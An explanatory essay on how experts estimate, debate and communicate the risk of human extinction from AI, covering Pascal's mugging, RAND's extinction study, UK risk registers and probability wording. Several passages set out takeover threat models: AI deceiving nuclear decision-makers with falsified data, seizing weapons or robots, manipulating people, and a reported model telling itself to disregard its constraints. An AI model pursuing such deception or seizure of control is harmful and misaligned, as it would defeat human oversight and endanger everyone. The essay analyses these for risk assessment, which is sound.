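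The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The assumed 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical research which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

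Before a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began operating, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. One influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that the argument was flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The analysis had treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but anyone able to ask the question must live somewhere that survived, however rare survival is. Their corrected estimate was under one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion held up even though their argument was flawed.

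*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem about a later collider, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. In a talk, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below one in 10^40 for a disaster involving black holes. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so the figure is a poor guide to how safe the collider is. Several independent arguments for safety are more reassuring than an even smaller probability, because they would all have to fail for the danger to be real.

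In the debate about AI, the formula matters most for people who put the risk at practically zero. Suppose a sceptic calculates a one in a million chance of extinction, but has a 5 percent chance of being wrong about how AI works, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The combined probability is about 1 in 2,000. The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose a pessimist says 90 percent, but has a 30 percent chance of relying on a bad argument, and would say 5 percent without it. The combined estimate is 64.5 percent. These inputs are invented, and real ones would be partly guesswork, because nobody can calculate the risk if their own reasoning is wrong. The formula can therefore show that a tiny estimate is overconfident without showing that the true risk is large.

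### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, people could win every argument by describing a bigger loss. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) retold it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance of repayment at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days for the one he gives up, and because he is committed to maximising the average, he hands over the wallet.

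Asking for stronger evidence doesn't fully solve the problem in Pascal's mugging, because the mugger can raise his offer just by saying a larger number, and the offer can grow faster than Pascal's doubt. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) makes the problem harder to dismiss by removing the mugger's claim to magic powers. In this version, he asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future and to the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it. A person who takes existential risk seriously may already accept those premises.

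Price replies that AI is different because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is about 38 trillion times the chance Pascal gave the mugger. The forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* also rejects the analogy, partly because people reason badly about infinities and very small probabilities.

One person's contribution to preventing a disaster may still have a very small chance of making the difference. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* compares this with voting. In an election with 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, and few people consider voting absurd for that reason. In any large project that either succeeds or fails, each dollar or hour of work adds only a tiny amount to the chance of success. According to a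 comment headed *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, the reasoning becomes Pascalian only if the whole project has a tiny chance of working.

Ord and colleagues address a related worry, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil in case it somehow ended the world. They answer that when nobody can describe a plausible way for an action to cause a disaster, not acting seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. This argument helps with the pencil case, but it is less useful against a mugger who offers an explanation of why his request matters.

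None of these replies solves the puzzle in general, but they show how someone can argue for precautions against AI without running into it, provided that the probability is credible and the loss is limited. Counting future generations makes the second condition harder to meet. In the invented example above, the threshold for an $80 billion precaution was 1 in 100,000, counting only people alive today. If the analyst adds 10,000 trillion possible future people at the same value per life, the threshold falls to about 1 in 125 billion, which is so low that almost any imagined catastrophe would justify the precaution. An analyst who wants to persuade sceptics therefore has a stronger case when counting only people alive today.

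### What precautions cost

A precaution can do harm of its own, and ignoring that harm makes the threshold for taking the precaution look lower than it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this point about the strong form of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) calls the strong form "literally paralyzing" because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein agreed that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can make sense, as with terrorism, but he objected to considering the risks on only one side.

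Sunstein thinks experts and ordinary people sometimes disagree about a technology because experts consider its benefits along with its harms, while ordinary people often look only at the harms. This may partly explain why AI experts in Pew's survey were so much more hopeful than the public, although the survey didn't test this explanation.

Suppose that delaying advanced AI would also delay medicines that could have saved 10 million lives. If the delay removed the whole risk of extinction, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as that risk was above 0.125 percent (10 million divided by 8 billion). If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 1.25 percent. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent should therefore support only the fully effective delay, while someone who accepts the AI experts' median of 3 percent should support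 both. Two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a law because they have different views of how well it would work.

Another approach, the maximin rule, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. In a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and the other to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If the probabilities are unknown, it seems sensible to give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid being shot. Sunstein doubts that AI is a similar case, because eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that applied maximin to hundreds of possible catastrophes could also spend everything on preventing just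 one of them.

Gardiner limits the maximin rule to credible threats, so it applies to fewer catastrophes. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI is a prime example of a technology to which maximin applies, and that regulating to reduce a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until someone can measure the costs and benefits. Despite his criticisms, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples.

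### Do the forecasters know anything special?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probability estimates themselves. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that people who forecast extinction through AI have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction through AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI and governments will develop.

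Accurate forecasts of events such as elections can't show whether the same person's 1 percent for extinction should have been one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. Telling from their scores which one is better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another. This is a serious problem for the threshold rule, which depends on telling such small probabilities apart.

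Narayanan and Kapoor think the mistake could do harm. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, but they don't think a government should restrict people's freedom because of a guess.

Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested expert judgements, and they can't avoid this by doing nothing, because that is also a choice. Price acknowledges that the engineers had an advantage over AI forecasters because they had designed the system whose failure they predicted. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that uncertainty applies to both sides, because the essay's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk is also a forecast about something that has never happened.

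The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further and recommends dismissing long-range forecasts that people hold with low confidence. But low confidence in an estimate is different from a low probability. Someone who doesn't know whether the risk is 0.01 percent or 10 percent has no grounds for treating it as zero.

Governments can sometimes act without a precise estimate. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worthwhile anywhere in that range. The same applies to AI if every credible estimate of the risk is high enough to justify a particular precaution. This is most likely for cheap measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

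For expensive measures, the estimates may fall on both sides of the threshold, so it matters who has to prove their case. Price puts the burden on those who dismiss the risk, because their mistake could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict other people, because a free society owes people a justification. Better forecasts would narrow this disagreement, but part of it is about what governments should be allowed to do to people when the evidence is poor.

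### "Is it likely?" and "Is it unlikely enough to ignore?"

Suppose a listener and an analyst both put the chance of extinction through AI at 1 in 1,000. The listener asks whether extinction is likely, concludes that it isn't, and says "that's not going to happen". The analyst asks whether the chance is small enough to ignore. The threshold for the $80 billion precaution is 1 in 100,000, and the chance is 100 times that, so the analyst says "we have to do something about it". Although they agree about the probability, the listener may think the analyst is predicting the end of the world, and the analyst may think the listener hasn't understood the danger.

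The analyst and the listener may also actually disagree. The listener may put the chance at one in a billion, doubt that the precaution would work, or think it costs too much. Each objection needs a different answer, and the analyst addresses none of them by repeating how terrible extinction would be.

Most polls can't separate these views. Voters in The Argument's poll were asked only whether extinction was likely, so those who didn't say it was may include both people who think the idea is absurd and people who would pay to reduce a 1 in 1,000 chance of it.

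## How security specialists build and test scenarios

Security specialists need a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route and with what means. They can't work out what to defend against from a probability alone, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction through AI. Intelligence analysts, government planners and computer-security engineers each build threat models differently. In the worst AI scenarios, the adversary is a system nobody has built yet, so specialists disagree about how much an analyst may assume about it.

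### Assuming the disaster and working backwards

The US Central Intelligence Agency teaches its analysts a technique called high-impact/low-probability analysis, one of the methods in its handbook *A Tradecraft Primer*. The handbook is meant to help analysts cope with incomplete information, adversaries who hide their intentions, and the limits of their own minds. *High-Impact Low-Probability Analysis*, a set of online notes by mattdot, lists Pearl Harbor, the Yom Kippur War and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as events that analysts had judged unlikely.

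The analyst first assumes that the event has happened, setting aside how likely it is. The analyst then works out one or more plausible routes to it in as much detail as possible, and lists possible triggers and warning signs to watch for on each route.

In an AI scenario, the event might be that governments can no longer switch off the AI systems running their power grids and armies. One route to it is that governments gradually delegate more decisions to these systems. A trigger could be a war in which each side gives its AI systems more authority because the other side has done so, and a warning sign would be that officials can no longer override a system's decisions.

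The attack on Pearl Harbor shows why analysts write such routes down. Ten days before it, on 27 November 1941, the US Navy sent its commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets. The officers who wrote the warning meant to alert Hawaii too, but they thought an attack there was improbable and didn't name it because they considered it implied.

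The economist Thomas Schelling argued in a foreword that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility they haven't studied looks strange to them, so they think it unlikely and therefore don't study it. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) applies his argument to AI.

Pavel and colleagues at RAND used a related method called assumption-based planning, in which the analyst identifies the assumptions behind a plan or scenario and chooses signposts that would show whether one of them is failing. After reviewing the literature and interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, the team wrote eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In "The AGI Coup", the arrival of AGI disempowers both the United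 States and its adversaries. The team chose the scenarios for impact rather than probability, and assumed from the start that AGI is possible and would transform the world.

A scenario that assumes an event is not evidence that the event is likely, however detailed it is, and neither is an exercise that rehearses it. In spring 2025 the Canadian think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a one-day exercise on AI and national security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because they are becoming more plausible. A day of discussion can expose gaps in a government's plans, but the claim that the scenarios are becoming more plausible needs evidence from outside the exercise.

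### The worst case that planners find plausible

British planners limit how extreme a scenario may be. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a confidential assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk once planners have excluded "highly unlikely extremes". Under older official guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and based on suitable background information.

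Officials write a scenario, then score its likelihood and impact, and panels of outside experts challenge the result. The scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. Officials give this a 5 to 25 percent chance within five years and the highest impact score. They don't expect exactly that pandemic. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses the same method, states that its scenarios are not predictions.

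The method depends on planners judging correctly what is plausible. Before 2020, the main British pandemic scenario was influenza, but the pandemic that came was a coronavirus. Limiting scenarios to plausible ones still has a practical purpose, because a hospital can stock beds and masks for a severe pandemic but can do little to prepare for one that kills every patient and doctor.

Extinction through AI does not fit easily into this system. The register has five bands of likelihood, the lowest being under 0.2 percent. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, and malicious acts over two. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was 3 percent by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years (a crude assumption), that comes to about 0.19 percent every five years, just inside the lowest band. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent comes to about 0.02 percent.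 The AI safety leaders' 25 percent, which also covered permanent disempowerment, comes to about 1.7 percent and would fall in the middle band.

Extinction would score 5 for impact, the maximum, but so does a national power outage. The register therefore can't show the difference in size that the expected-loss argument depends on. An official could apply the method correctly and still give no special attention to a risk that a philosopher would put first.

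The UK government mainly treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually wears down security, the economy or people's way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks, including the use and capability of AI. The guide to the 2026 register keeps AI in this category and lists no AI catastrophe among the most significant risks. Its main example of AI's effects is that cyber attacks become faster, more efficient and easier to launch. Defence Online (2026) reported seven new risks in the register, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems.

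In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, didn't say whether it would, but replied that such scenarios were already in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Officials have therefore written scenarios for loss of control, and the guide isn't evidence that the British government considers it a fantasy. But officials keep these scenarios apart from those for floods and power cuts, with which people might compare them.

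### Looking for the way a system fails

Computer-security engineers are used to adversaries who do things nobody planned for. In his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, Bruce Schneier wrote that most engineers think about how to make something work, while security engineers think about how someone could make it fail. His example was a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. Schneier noticed that the company would send the ants to any address a customer wrote on the card.

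Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this habit to AI in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. An engineer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief stealing a file of passwords and adds protection to the file. An engineer with the security mindset stores only a scrambled form of each password, which is hard to unscramble, so a thief who steals the file gains much less. The second design is safer because it depends on fewer assumptions about what the thief can do.

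An AI developer who blocks every bad behaviour they can think of is like the first engineer. A system more capable than its developer may find one they missed. Even the racing program that went in circles exploited a gap in its instructions. Yudkowsky therefore wants developers to have a reason to believe a system is safe that doesn't depend on having imagined every failure.

In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), Schneier criticised a way of reasoning that looks similar, in which people imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. They count the dangers of an action but not its benefits, and they expect their opponents to prove that the nightmare is impossible. The method can also support opposite policies. A nuclear power station could melt down, but a country that refuses to build one could run out of electricity and collapse into disorder.

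The two essays are compatible. The security mindset is a way of finding weaknesses, and a list of weaknesses isn't enough to decide which to fix first or how much to spend. Schneier does disagree with Huw Price, who puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. Schneier thinks putting it there is part of the mistake.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind Michael Vermeer's article in Scientific American. Vermeer, a scientist, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They were sceptical about the danger and about whether numerical forecasts of extinction help anyone make policy. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a convincing scenario of extinction through AI, so a single such scenario would have refuted it. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed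 in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

RAND researchers began with nuclear war, examining three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI models a part in the decision to launch, an AI system could deceive the people who decide with propaganda or falsified technical data, or an AI system could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Gulf News reported that the researchers judged that strict safeguards currently prevent this, but that the situation could change if governments bring AI into the decision.

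Even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because the explosions couldn't reach everyone directly. The explosions would throw up less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons.

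The team found extinction from engineered disease harder to dismiss. They couldn't determine whether it was likely, but they couldn't rule it out. An AI system would have to acquire, design, process, weaponise and release the pathogens, then find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. It would need human help or robots capable of general physical work, and it would have to keep running after the people who maintain power stations and data centres had died.

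In the last case, someone deliberately overheats the planet. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could survive near the poles, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, would make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI system would have to organise the manufacturing and hide it from international monitors. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis. Although this is the physically strongest case, the team said that AI's part in causing it was unclear.

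An attacker could combine methods. For example, a pathogen wouldn't have to remain more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A society that had already collapsed would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Across the three cases, the team identified four things an AI system would need, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

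- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed
- the ability to survive and keep working without human maintainers

Vermeer said none of these cases could happen by accident, but he thought someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. A newspaper could fairly report that RAND found extinction through AI very difficult, or that RAND couldn't rule it out, and the two headlines would give their readers opposite impressions of the study.

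Other scholars have also concluded that extinction would be difficult to cause. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. People would also have to miss the threat or fail to respond to it in time. The authors still think some possible catastrophes are large enough to cause extinction.

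Vermeer rejected halting AI development because people would lose large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain disaster. He recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving monitoring for pandemics, and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would reduce the danger whether or not AI was the cause.

The study covered only the death of every human, so its findings reveal little about permanent loss of control in a world where people survive. The first of the four requirements also excludes a scenario that worries many AI safety researchers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in a CNN article that Scripps News carried in September 2026. If AI systems had a goal that more computers would help them reach, and didn't care about people, they might change the world until humans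 couldn't live in it. Extinction would be a side effect, much like the destruction of an ants' nest when people build a road.

### The reply about time

The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies and publicises existential risk, objected to RAND's study a month after it came out. It asked why a future AI system should limit itself to three methods that people already know. More interestingly, it objected that RAND had asked how an AI system could kill everyone while people resisted. The Observatory thinks the system would more likely take control first, and conquerors seldom need to kill most of the people they conquer.

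Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' roughly 9 million people, or about one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI system that had gained control in a similar way could later cause human extinction, if that served its goals, by any means and over any length of time.

Unlimited time would remove several of the obstacles to extinction that RAND identified. An AI system in control would not need to hide a chemical plant. It could keep human maintainers alive until robots had replaced them, and it could search for isolated communities for centuries. It would still need the objective of causing extinction, unless extinction were a side effect.

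The Rotterdam comparison is weaker at explaining how an AI system would first take control. The Germans already had an army in the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and soldiers and police to run the country afterwards. An AI system would need a substitute for these forces. The Observatory suggests that a system could manipulate people through the media, or hire them with money stolen from banks. It concedes that this is speculative and that calculation can't do much to prove or disprove it.

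Robots could eventually provide the physical force. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. Soares regards Elon Musk's planned Optimus robots as a potential weak point, but CNN points out that Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling them to consumers.

The reply therefore doesn't refute RAND's findings about nuclear war or disease. It places the hardest step earlier, at taking control rather than killing the last survivors, and the study didn't analyse taking control separately.

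### Specialists who disagree

Schneier signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, but within days he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The headlines focused on "extinction", and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to that word.

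In a 2018 book, Schneier quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects a series of less capable and merely annoying machines long before any dangerous ones. Schneier concluded that people would see new security risks coming well in advance, which made him less worried about extinction. He still worried about catastrophes, because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are open to what he calls class breaks, in which one flaw lets an attacker defeat every system of the same type at once.

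Schneier's 2023 argument depends on AI improving slowly enough for people to react. Some incidents since then could count as the early warnings he expected. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". Someone who agrees with Schneier can say that developers noticed the problem before it did serious harm. A pessimist can answer that a warning helps only if people change course in response.

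Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who called the extinction arguments "sci-fi", told Gulf News that they appeal to a "childish style of thinking". Those remarks show what one experienced specialist believes, but they give others little to check because he didn't say in them which step of the argument fails. He also advises OpenAI on frontier risk, so he may not dismiss every warning about AI.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be wrong. In her view, unfalsifiable claims resemble religious arguments. No observation could count against a prediction about AI if its defenders answer every obstacle by saying that a cleverer system would find a way round it.

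Scripps News also quotes her on the obstacle that nuclear facilities present. They are "air-gapped", or physically separate from the public internet, and engineers build them to much stricter standards than ordinary software. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. This supports her point that software can't simply reach such systems over the internet, but it also shows that an attacker can cross an air gap with a person's help. RAND also included persuading or deceiving people among the abilities an AI system would need.

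Specialists in the physical threats tend to ask about details that AI researchers leave out. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who has a doctorate in microbiology, said that making a pathogen depends on the right sequence, temperature, order and environment, and that one mistake can ruin the attempt. He added that designs for chemical weapons are openly available, but attacks are rare because laws and controls on supplies work. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who works on nuclear risk, said that very few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons.

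AI safety researchers think some of these obstacles are easier to overcome. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, finds it easy to imagine a much more capable system tricking a person into making and releasing a virus, since people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run. Soares thinks the route hardly matters. He fears a system that could "start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes", or with more advanced technology that nobody has thought of.

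### An adversary with no stated limits

Most of these disagreements are ultimately about whether analysts may include in a threat model an adversary that is more capable than any person and that nobody can yet describe.

Security specialists often defend against attacks they can't describe. A bank that guards only against methods it has already seen is vulnerable to a thief who invents a new one. Some AI safety researchers compare this to playing against a much stronger chess program. A player can be confident of losing but can't predict all the program's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does.

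The comparison works for chess because the rules are fixed and the program has a record of beating people. But no AI system has such a record against humanity, and the physical world imposes delays that chess doesn't. A more intelligent system might need fewer experiments to make a pathogen, but Xing's account of the process suggests that it couldn't do all the work by thinking.

Cryptographers plan for unknown attackers by assuming limits on the attacker's resources without assuming a particular method of attack. A secret key of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The designer therefore knows that guessing will fail, whoever the attacker is. A long key doesn't protect against a mathematical shortcut, so cryptographers also publish their designs and invite other experts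 to break them.

The adversary Soares describes has no comparable limits. If it can overcome any obstacle, no defence is better than another, and the only sensible precaution is not to build it. Soares would accept that conclusion. Xing calls appeals to an intelligence nobody can fathom "handwaving". He thinks they are fine in casual conversation or a debate, but that laws need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

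RAND's study falls between these positions. It allowed for a very capable adversary that wants extinction, but limited it to known physics and three known threats. These limits let others check and dispute the results, but they also excluded methods that people haven't discovered, which are what Soares fears.

The four requirements suggest a way to narrow the disagreement. Researchers can test how well AI systems deceive people, operate laboratory equipment or industrial controls, and keep themselves running without help. Weak performance would be evidence against a near-term catastrophe, while strong performance would weaken the objection that the danger is imaginary. Such tests would meet part of Khlaaf's demand. But tests of today's systems can't establish the limits of later ones, so specialists who accept every result could still disagree about how quickly these abilities will grow and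 whether they will ever be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Governments can make some preparations without settling this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, reports on a series of RAND exercises about a robot insurgency. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before any crisis. British planners similarly prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of power or water. These plans would be useful in many AI emergencies, but they assume that people will still be able to carry them out.

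## What a probability means to the person who hears it

Analysts who have built a scenario must also tell others how likely it is. They can use a word such as "unlikely" or a number such as 10 percent, and listeners often misread both. People disagree about what the words mean, even when they chose the wording together. A number states the likelihood more clearly, but the listener may not know whether it is a measurement, a personal judgement or an attempt to raise an alarm. Millions of people faced this problem in September 2026, when a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

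### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence officers judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its allies that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the officers responsible, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed the odds were much lower.

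Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. They had all agreed to the sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the forecast.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a chart of words and odds. They dropped their first version, which had 11 grades, because the evidence was rarely good enough for such fine distinctions. The second had five, from "almost certain" (93 percent, give or take 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7 percent, give or take 5). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility", so an analyst would have to give rough odds or admit to having no basis for any.

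Some colleagues resisted, and one accused Kent of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Kent called these opponents "poets", but he conceded that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning of a carefully chosen word.

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about the meaning of words like "probably". They largely agreed on "probably", and 90 percent of analysts gave an answer within 10 points of 75 percent. Only 49 percent of analysts came that close to the most common answer for "serious possibility".

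The survey also covered "could", the verb in "AI could kill us all". The most common answer was 50 percent, but Wark found too little agreement to call it a consensus. Kent listed "could" as a synonym for "possible", a word to which he attached no odds. One listener may therefore take "could" to mean even odds, while another may take it to mean only that the event is possible.

### The official scale

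US intelligence agencies now have an official scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of these sets of terms:

| Phrase | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
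| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They should also make clear which outcome they mean and when it might happen.

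On this scale, a 10 percent chance of human extinction is "very unlikely". An analyst could follow the rules exactly and still leave most readers reassured, because the phrases describe how likely an event is, not how bad it would be. The scale also stops at 1 percent, so it has no phrase for a 1 in 1,000 risk or for the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent.

A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief says many analysts don't consult the scale. The writer finds it cumbersome and thinks plain words serve readers better. The article calls analysts "quite unlikely" to use the scale and defines that as less than 30 percent of the time, which doesn't match any of the official ranges.

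### How readers understand "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also defines its probability terms with numbers. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 percent, and "very unlikely" means one below 10 percent. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these terms as the IPCC intends.

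Researchers recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences from a 2007 IPCC report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table for converting probability terms to numbers at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term. One group saw the IPCC's range, and the other saw a narrower one.

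When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 percent, more than three times the IPCC's upper limit. The conversion table helped little. Of the people who could open it, 7.5 percent gave a range for "very unlikely" that fitted the IPCC's definition, compared with 4.6 percent of those without it. Printing numbers beside the words lowered the median to 17 percent and, across the four main terms, cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53 to 41 percent.

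The volunteers also underestimated high probabilities. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent.

A later study collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, told the IPCC that readers in every sample placed its statements closer to 50 percent than the authors intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that readers understood the probability terms as intended 27 percent of the time without numbers and 40 percent with them. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that numbers helped most with the most extreme terms, for which they doubled the rate of correct readings.

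Printed numbers therefore help, but most answers were still wrong. Budescu thinks this is partly because the IPCC's definitions are more extreme than ordinary usage. He recommended changing the definitions to match how people use the words, and always printing a numerical range beside the words.

An analyst who thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 1 percent and calls it "very unlikely" may therefore lead some listeners to imagine a much higher number. The experiments were about climate, and some of the sentences contained confusing double negatives, so the 33 percent figure may not apply to AI. But the bias towards the middle appeared in every country Budescu's team studied.

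The word "unlikely" can also make people take a danger less seriously. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) objects to the IPCC's preference for negative terms such as "unlikely" over positive ones such as "a small probability". Both can describe the same number, but "unlikely" draws attention to the outcome not happening. Someone could overestimate the probability it refers to and still take the word as a reason to ignore the danger.

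### A frequency, a belief or an alarm

A number avoids some of these problems, but the listener has to work out what kind of number it is. Some percentages are measured frequencies, which anyone can check against records. For example, road crashes kill more than a million people a year, or roughly 0.01 percent of the world's population, according to HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;*, which contrasts such risks with AI.

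A p(doom) is a subjective probability, which is a statement of belief. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance finds it about as believable as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. L'Express's *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* traces the term p(doom) to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with making it popular.

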